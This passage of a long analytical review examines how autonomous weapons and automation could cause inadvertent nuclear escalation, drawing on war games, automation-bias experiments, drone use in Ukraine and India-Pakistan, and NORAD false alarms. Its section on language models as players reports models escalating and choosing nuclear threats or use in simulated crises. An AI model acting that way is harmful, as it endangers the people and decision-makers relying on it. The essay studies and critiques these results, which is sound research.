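*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and better-controlled game about an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. The 214 players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and formed 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president during a fictional standoff near Taiwan in 2026, with Chinese militia boats manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

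The teams first had to recommend rules for a new AI system that linked the ships' defences and could choose targets and fire without human approval. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two parts of the briefing:

- Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others that it had done so 95–99% of the time.
- Some read that the system had only basic training and safety evaluation in simulation and that only part of the crew had used it. Others read that the crew was well trained and that testing had included stressful conditions very similar to those in the standoff.

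Neither change had a statistically detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, even though the difference in accuracy was large. In 300 encounters, the less accurate system would misjudge 45 to 90 vessels or aircraft, and the more accurate one 3 to 15. The information about testing is even more directly relevant to unfamiliar environments, because players learned from it whether the system had been tested in conditions like those it would face.

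The sample was too small to show that experts ignore such information. If the teams were evenly divided, each comparison was between two groups of about 24 teams. By a standard calculation, an effect would need to be about 40 percentage points for a comparison of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An example is a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing an option. An effect of 20 points could matter a great deal to a navy but would probably have gone undetected.

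In the second part of the game, the president activated the system regardless of the team's advice. An American destroyer then fired on the militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. The organisers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. In one version China moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and in the other it condemned the attack, called for calm and withdrew its boats. China's posture affected the teams' responses.

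Teams that had chosen aggressive options earlier had a 94% probability of choosing them again, while teams that had chosen calming options had a 65% probability of choosing aggressive ones. These figures overstate how warlike the players were, because Lamparth and colleagues counted gathering foreign intelligence and deterring further attacks as aggressive. They acknowledge that their classification is subjective.

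The game does not test how the other side would interpret a malfunction, which matters most to whether it is mistaken for an attack. The players were on the side that owned the weapon and knew it had failed, while a script determined what China believed. A better test would put experts on the Chinese side, tell them only that an American ship had fired, and vary what they knew about the ship's software. The list of responses also had no explicit nuclear option, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have chosen one.

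### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had security professionals play through similar crises in which an opponent shot down either a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone. Teams that lost a drone tended to retaliate less. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and argues that leaders feel less pressure to retaliate when there is no crew to mourn or rescue.

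His result is evidence against escalation pathways that depend on a state responding forcefully to the loss of its own machine. In the earlier example, an autonomous undersea vehicle from state A rammed one of state B's missile submarines. If B then sank A's other vehicles, A would lose equipment but no sailors, and its leaders might not retaliate. The result is less reassuring about B's response to the collision itself, because the submarine had a crew and carried part of B's nuclear deterrent.

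Restraint after each loss could also encourage more attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses two crewed aircraft a year to hostile fire and retaliates 40% of the time, an average of 0.8 retaliations a year. If it switches to drones and retaliates only 10% of the time, but its rivals now shoot down ten a year, the average rises to one. The yearly risk is slightly higher even though each incident is safer. Attackers have less to fear from shooting at a machine, which may also be one reason crewed forces looked like a better deterrent in RAND's game.

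Pilots on the ground flew the drones in Lin-Greenberg's war games, so both sides could assume that a person had chosen the flight path. With an autonomous vehicle, leaders also have to judge whether anyone intended it to be where it was. His games compare the value people place on crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so they provide little evidence about how leaders would judge this.

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, convened a war game on uncrewed systems and argued that current rules for encounters at sea and in the air fit them badly. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, some rules require a lookout at all times, which a vessel without a crew cannot provide. An opponent who sees such a vessel break a rule may be unable to tell whether its operator is being reckless or the vessel cannot comply.

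### Trusting a machine's answer

Many proposed safeguards rely on a person checking a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without checking it, can make these safeguards much weaker than they look. Suppose a system misidentifies 20% of vessels in unfamiliar water, and an operator who checks properly catches four in five of those errors. If the operator properly checks every identification, the error rate falls to 4%. If the operator checks only one in ten, the error rate is 18.4%, only slightly better than with no operator.

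Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. The researchers compared how readily participants in each group changed their answers and examined how this varied with their knowledge and experience of AI.

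People with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. On this evidence, a short introductory course could leave an operator more prone to automation bias than no training. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected the answers.

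Horowitz and Kahn studied members of the public, who faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer. Trained operators may be more careful, or they may defer to the machine more because they are tired and in a hurry. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how knowledge affects trust than of the error rate in a military control room.

Horowitz expects experience to correct misplaced trust. This is plausible where operators see the machine make mistakes and learn to recognise them, but it is less reassuring for unfamiliar environments. An operator who has watched a system succeed hundreds of times off the home coast has good reason to trust it there, and may trust it just as much in icy water where it has never operated.

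*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, concluded that the escalation risk people perceive is unlikely to depend on which side has the more capable AI. This finding counts against the idea that a lead in AI will by itself frighten a rival into war, but it does not settle how that rival would respond to a malfunction.

### Automated nuclear threats

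RAND's players used machine autonomy to signal resolve in a conventional conflict. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the same idea with nuclear threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer might make the threat more believable by giving up some ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

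The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version, Russian leaders kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched it on.

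Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each citizen read one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order. The table gives the MPs' average estimates.

| Russian threat | Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
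| Vague warning | 34.3% | Not reported |
| Explicit threat under human control | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Explicit threat with automated launch | 39.1% | 28.2% |

The automated threat reduced the share of MPs who would support an attack by 13.3 percentage points compared with the vague warning, and by about 9 points compared with the explicit threat under human control. In a group of 117, that is about 16 people for the first comparison and 10 or 11 for the second. Reporting the effects as "13%" and "9%" could mislead readers. If 60% of MPs supported an attack under the human-controlled threat, a fall of 9 percentage points would leave 51%, while a fall of 9% would leave about 55%.

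Only the 9-point difference measures the effect of automation alone, because the automated threat differs from the vague warning in explicitness as well as automation. Subtracting those 9 points from the gap between the vague warning and the automated threat suggests that making the threat explicit accounted for only about 4 points. Automation therefore looks like the more important change when the researchers divide MPs into supporters and everyone else. The order reverses on the original seven-point scale, where the explicit threat moved the average by 0.39 points and automation moved it by a further 0.18. Because the sample of MPs was so small, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

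The MPs also did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, although credibility was supposed to explain why it worked. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither.

Automation had a clearer effect on the public. In the first survey, people rated nuclear use more than 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat than under the human-controlled one. About 20% strongly opposed attacking under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% under the human-controlled one. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference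 in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The two groups also disagreed about accidents. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points, while the MPs' estimates barely changed. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more faith in a government's testing. If officials elsewhere share that faith, they may be slow to accept that a malfunction caused an incident. However, the question was about a nuclear launch system, and MPs might judge an undersea drone differently.

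This experiment is mainly evidence about why a government might choose automation, since the system in the scenario never malfunctions. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs' views on credibility make the incentive to automate launches "somewhat limited". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their 2026 article in War on the Rocks, again discusses the possible advantage for the state making the threat. In a real crisis, governments would have classified intelligence, allies to consult and much more to lose than people completing a questionnaire.

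Some war games let players use nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) ran a series of these games with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Some teams secretly had a way to hack their rival's nuclear command system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, many of those teams used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

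Many players in those games attacked a network they knew nuclear forces depended on, which weakens the hope that real attackers would leave such a network alone. The players attacked deliberately, though, so the games offer only indirect evidence about an autonomous munition that hits such a network by mistake. Players may also be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a game because nobody will die.

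### Language models as players

A war game with human experts takes months to organise, while language models can play the same crisis thousands of times. In these simulations, the models choose policies from written descriptions. They do not steer vehicles or interpret sonar, so their choices are not evidence about how autonomous systems behave in the field. The simulations could help predict how people would act in a crisis if language models were good substitutes for human decision-makers.

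Lamparth and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with human teams in their Taiwan war game. The models chose actions as often as the human teams did for between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions. But telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may simulate human players better, but testing that would require another comparison with people.

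Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early simulation in 2024. They put models in charge of invented countries, and most of the models escalated and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Their study prompted much of the later work, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models lead opposing states through 21 simulated crises. He found nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, which some headlines reported as nuclear launches. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* says that in 95% of games at least one side "chose to deploy tactical nuclear weapons", which readers could easily take to mean launches too. Models used nuclear weapons in some games, but the 95% figure does not measure how often.

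Payne also found that a threat was more likely to make the other model escalate than to make it yield. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, explicit nuclear threats made MPs somewhat less willing to attack. The scenarios were too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about using models to predict how leaders would respond to threats.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among fixed responses to written scenarios, including 76 about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Two of the five available responses were nuclear, so choosing at random would have given 40%. Nearly all the nuclear choices of the model with the highest rate were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear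 weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

The models' answers depended on the wording of the scenario and often changed when a question was repeated. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose them more often. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the answer options in a different order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A result from one run of one scenario could therefore change if the scenario were run again.

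Other simulations have ended more calmly. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries and, based on Rivera's and Payne's results, expected them to escalate. The players avoided war at first, although they made nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

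*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. It recommends detailed scenarios that draw on military doctrine, past crises and exercises with people, and treats the results as exploration instead of prediction. More detail would make a simulation more useful for finding overlooked possibilities, such as an accident that both sides have reason to hide. Estimating how often leaders would escalate after such an accident would still require evidence about people.

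## Autonomous systems in recent wars involving nuclear-armed states

Two recent wars show how governments responded to real attacks close to nuclear forces. Ukraine has used drones to attack Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Most accounts of how these weapons behaved come from the armed forces involved or the manufacturers, and both have reasons to exaggerate or hide what the software did.

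### What drones do when jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers them by live video. Jamming often cuts the connection just before the strike, because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described how a widely used targeting system called VGI-9 deals with this. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target in the video and locks on to it. After that, the software steers the dive even if the link fails, but without the link nobody can correct a bad choice of target.

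According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of missions that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who want to sell the equipment. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots. Front-line operators told CSIS that these pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so the software would make them only 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful. A hit means landing within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", which is accurate enough to strike a tank or a trench but not a chosen part of one.

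These rates measure how well the software follows a target that a pilot has picked, not how well it recognises targets. Civilian tests found much larger losses in recognition than in flight control when conditions changed, and Ukrainian experience looks similar. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators have to check each automatic lock. CSIS is more optimistic and says the software can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool people. Volkov's account deserves more weight on this point because he has to deal with the software's mistakes, but he gives no error rate.

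Even a low error rate could matter if nobody checked the targets the software locked on to. Suppose the software mistakes one puddle in 200 for a vehicle, and a drone flies over 400 puddles and two real vehicles. If it detects both vehicles, it will also lock on to two puddles on average, so about half its targets will be wrong. The problem is worse for a drone searching for mobile missile launchers, because they are rarer than trucks.

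The war also shows how quickly engineers can adapt a system to new conditions when they have access to those conditions. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone to military requirements from the early 2010s, for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. They told CSIS that the new drone's camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough ground features from higher up, and that they later extended it to 300 metres.

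Ukrainian engineers also retrain their recognition software frequently as Russian units change their camouflage. The Russian company Kronshtadt sells Mushtra-E, a system that automates such retraining with pictures from the user's own drones. This retraining depends on a steady supply of combat data. A navy that wants its vehicles to recognise a rival's missile submarines will have few encounters to learn from, and it can't run experiments near those submarines without creating the danger it wants to avoid.

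AI-guided drones were rare when CSIS did its research. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones began to use AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that longer-range ones began sustained attacks on Russian supply convoys in spring 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites analysts' assessment that these longer-range drones made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The success rate cannot be calculated without the number of launches.

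### Drones that choose their own targets

Reports of fully autonomous weapons can mislead, because people often use "autonomous" to mean only that nobody was on board. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three to eight drones. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a true swarm exist but have not yet been combined.

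Some advertised systems may never have reached the battlefield. Kronshtadt promised a large drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no public evidence that Russia had used such a swarm, and her Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm its use.

Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, thinks Russia has "likely" fielded one type of fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but no equipment for receiving a pilot's commands. Ukrainian observers also reported that the drones picked targets independently and used painted markings to stay together in groups. The physical evidence makes remote control unlikely. The claim about target selection is weaker, because an observer on the ground sees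 only where a drone went, and a drone flying to stored coordinates may look much the same.

A strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides more detailed evidence. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a small Russian Molniya drone killed a student and two men near a petrol station. Later stories, such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), repeat his report without independently confirming it.

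Kramer's sources, who were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, believe that operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left it to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The Cipher Brief's experts say such machines perform worst in changing conditions, but this drone had to find a fixed building. Investigators found no antennas on the Molniya drones, and the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. This is evidence against a pilot steering by radio, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The case for self-targeting therefore depends on the onboard computer. Ukrainian officials said its memory was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target.

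Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that two other recovered drones contained its Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but this does not verify what software they ran. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons that use Western chips. The account is detailed and plausible, but it rests mainly on one side's investigation.

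The drone never reached the petrol station's tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If so, the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure, a detail missing from headlines about a machine deciding to kill. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality, so the street may have been unlike those in its training. Nobody has shown that an unfamiliar street caused the crash, and drones flown by human pilots also hit walls.

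The evidence for an earlier case is even weaker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters set to destroy everything they found had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to say its product works.

None of these reports involves nuclear forces, though Ukraine's own tests may come closer to doing so. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, where Russia has long based ships and missile units that can fire dual-capable missiles. He did not say what kinds of targets the drones were meant to select.

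### Russia's early-warning radars and bombers

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite pictures showed damage to the site. A few days later another drone attacked a similar radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan, though the damage there was less clear. These radars watch for ballistic missiles, mainly to warn Russia of a nuclear attack.

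An American official told the Washington Post that the United States was worried about the strikes and that the radars had not been helping Russia's war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said that Russia did use them to track Ukrainian military activity. Entanglement theory predicts this kind of dispute over a sensor's purpose.

Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI count a radar strike among Ukraine's uses of AI-enabled drones, but little information about the software is public. The radar stations' locations were well known, and a drone can reach a large fixed building by following stored coordinates. The strikes show that cheap uncrewed aircraft can reach nuclear warning systems, but they are not evidence that a learned system selected one as a target.

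On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers in an operation called Spiderweb. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them near several airbases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the SBU used 117 drones, with as many operators. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear missiles but which Russia also uses to fire conventional ones at Ukraine.

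The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) calls the attack semi-autonomous and says autonomy handled navigation, timing and keeping the drones out of each other's way. Yamada and Schaefer both work for companies that sell autonomous systems, and they declare this interest. The Cipher Brief stresses that the operation relied heavily on human direction. The accounts are compatible, because people chose the airbases and the aircraft while software helped some drones reach them. Only Ukraine can say how many drones finished without a pilot, and it has not published the flight records.

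Spiderweb came closer than any other known drone attack to the counterforce strike that nuclear strategists fear. It destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force with conventional weapons, and Russia seems to have had no warning. Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine.

#### What Russia's doctrine covers

Russia revised its published nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, between the radar strikes and Spiderweb. One of its conditions for possible nuclear use is reliable information that an enemy has launched a mass attack by aircraft, missiles or drones and that they have crossed Russia's border. In the 2020 version, the condition about incoming launches covered only ballistic missiles. Both versions also list an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces.

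The wording about drones is broad, but Russia has not acted on it. Its defence ministry has repeatedly reported more than a hundred Ukrainian drones in a single night. Either Russia's leaders don't regard these as a "mass" attack as the doctrine uses the term, or they think the condition allows them to consider nuclear use but doesn't commit them to it. The doctrine's text supports the second reading, since it lists circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

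Spiderweb's drones took off inside Russia, so the condition about crossing the border did not strictly apply. The other condition fits better because the attack destroyed nuclear-capable bombers, though Russia could still have retaliated with missiles from silos and submarines. An attack on an early-warning radar might fit that condition too. Russia's leaders could therefore have used the wording in both cases to justify nuclear threats or even nuclear use.

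Published doctrine is a poor guide to a state's real threshold for nuclear use because governments also write it to frighten opponents. A vague condition may deter more attacks than a precise one, but it gives an opponent's engineers no clear limit to build into their software. They can program a drone to stay out of a certain area, but if the doctrine refers to a "mass attack", they do not know how many drones would count as one.

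### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan matched the usual theory more closely, since both countries have nuclear weapons. India began with missile and air strikes on 7 May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days, each side sent drones into the other's territory. Indian officials said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. These figures come from the two governments, each of which had reason to present the other as reckless and its own defences as effective.

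The Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, or an operator can guide it by video and call off the attack. Neither side has published how it set its weapons. If India used the Harop's homing mode against air-defence radars, the weapon behaved autonomously, but it didn't need machine learning. The conflict confirms that nuclear-armed neighbours will use large numbers of uncrewed weapons against each other, but it provides no confirmed case of a weapon using machine learning to select targets.

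The most dangerous attacks used missiles rather than autonomous systems. India fired them at Pakistani airbases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Kristensen and Korda assess that some of the bases had nuclear missions.

False reports added to the danger. Social media users claimed that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place, which left Indian officials with contradictory statements from which to judge Pakistan's intentions.

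Matt Korda, who studies nuclear forces for SIPRI, said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". The headline of ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) is stronger than his statement. Korda identified a risk, but he did not report that either government had come close to using nuclear weapons, and he did not mention drones.

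Drones could make this combination worse. If a loitering munition lost its way and crashed beside a storage site, photographs of the wreckage would make a false story about a nuclear attack much easier to believe. Pakistan would have to check the site and the story while it was under attack elsewhere. Similar confusion could arise in peacetime, but there would be more time to sort it out, as there was when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

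SIPRI explains that geography both raises and lowers the threshold for using nuclear weapons. A country has reason not to use them against a neighbour, because radioactive fallout could drift back over its own territory. But missiles would arrive within minutes, leaving leaders less time to check a warning. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has not.

### Attacks at sea

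Evidence from the sea is much scarcer, although in theory some of the greatest danger is underwater. In December 2025 the SBU said that its underwater drones had badly damaged a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Russia denied that the submarine was damaged. Kilo-class submarines can fire Kalibr cruise missiles, which some analysts consider dual-capable, but they are not part of Russia's main nuclear deterrent. The SBU did not say how much the drones had done on their own. As far as is publicly known, no autonomous vessel had a confirmed encounter with a nuclear missile submarine in the first nine months of 2026.

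### The argument from non-escalation

None of these events led to nuclear use, which is good evidence against any theory that an attack on nuclear forces leads almost automatically to a nuclear response. The attacks on radars and bombers were deliberate, and Russia's leaders did not use nuclear weapons even after losing about ten bombers. They would probably not use them because one drone had strayed over an airbase.

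But there are very few cases. The two radar strikes, Spiderweb and India's strikes on Pakistani bases make four trials, if we generously assume that they were independent and equally dangerous. If the chance of nuclear use in each were 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four. By the usual 5% standard, the record therefore rules out only risks above 53% per event.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the risk of nuclear use in each such event is 50% or 0.1%. After four events without nuclear use, the analyst should give the higher figure about a 6% chance of being right. If the choice is instead between 5% and 0.1%, the chance given to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 45%. Yet at a 5% risk per event, nuclear use would become more likely than not within 14 events. The record is therefore strong evidence against very low thresholds for nuclear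 use, but almost no evidence against risks of a few per cent, which would still be large enough to worry about.

Most strategists who study inadvertent escalation have claimed only that attacks on entangled forces raise the risk of it, so the record doesn't refute them. But the record does make some scenarios look less likely, especially those in which leaders respond to the first loss of a nuclear asset as if they were about to lose their whole deterrent.

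The attacker's identity also matters. Acton worried that a state might see the loss of its early-warning sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed its radar strikes with a nuclear attack. Russia might have reacted very differently to an American drone at Armavir. The conflict between India and Pakistan is a better test because either country could have followed its conventional strikes with nuclear ones. But it is a single case, and it ended after four days with the help of outside diplomacy.

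Russia also had little difficulty understanding Spiderweb, because Ukraine claimed responsibility the same day and released video of the attack. An accident such as the hypothetical submarine collision may be harder to interpret than a deliberate attack, even if it does less damage.

More important, there is no confirmed case in these wars of a machine-learning system malfunctioning near nuclear forces, which is the event this debate is mainly about. Drones that pick their own targets seem to have become more common only in 2025 and 2026, after the radar strikes and largely after Spiderweb. Their reported attacks were on trucks, soldiers and petrol stations.

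Near misses may also have gone unreported. If Russia had raised the alert level of some nuclear units after losing a radar, or if a Russian officer had briefly mistaken a drone attack for something larger, the government would have little reason to reveal it. Several dangerous moments of the Cold War became public only years later. Korda's warning about India and Pakistan is an informed outsider's judgement, and officials in both countries may know of incidents that suggest it is too mild or too alarming.

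Finally, these wars have not turned nuclear partly because the attackers chose not to hit some nuclear sites. India was careful to deny striking Kirana Hills, and Ukraine has attacked bombers and radars but is not known to have attacked stores of nuclear warheads. People who understood the political meaning of these sites chose the targets. A drone that picks its own targets can avoid such sites only if someone has marked them in advance, and the attacker may not know where secret storage sites and mobile launchers are.

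## Accidents and near misses with automated weapons and warning systems

The drone attacks on Russia and the fighting between India and Pakistan left few reliable records of how automated systems behaved. Some older accidents are better documented because investigators could question crews, examine recorded data and publish their findings. These cases show how people react when an automated system fails or encounters conditions its designers did not plan for.

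### Test data on live screens, November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which operated from a bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was responsible for warning the United States and Canada of missile attacks. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors and radars tracked missiles in flight, so a real attack should have shown up on two unrelated types of sensor. NORAD's computers sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. These command posts also received some satellite and radar data directly.

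Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, but the data came from a simulation. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained what had happened in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which William Odom, a White House aide, passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within a minute, and a conference of commanders judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war had left without him.

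Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but popular accounts describe a more dangerous response. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) writes that nuclear forces went on full alert. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but his account deserves more weight because he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of the event. Bomber crews did board their aircraft during a false alarm in June 1980, and later writers may have merged the two events.

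Accounts also conflict on what NORAD itself concluded after eight minutes. The headline of a study by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, states that NORAD decided an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD decided there was no attack, which fits the other records much better.

In November 1979, NORAD was testing software on its computers when a simulated attack passed into the live warning display. Nobody could reproduce how this happened, and NORAD's commander did not know whether the error was human, technical or both. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the best-known explanation, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the false alarm it got a separate test centre for $16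 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

Both governments accepted that the alarm was an accident but still quarrelled over it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets were right to worry.

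### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which told them there was no sign of a launch. SAC's duty officer still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

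Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post concluded within minutes that the missile warning data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the missile numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the take-off was part of a procedure already under way. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

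People were involved at every step, but SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. An officer who follows such an instruction provides little more protection than a program would. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions. NORAD also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other command posts.

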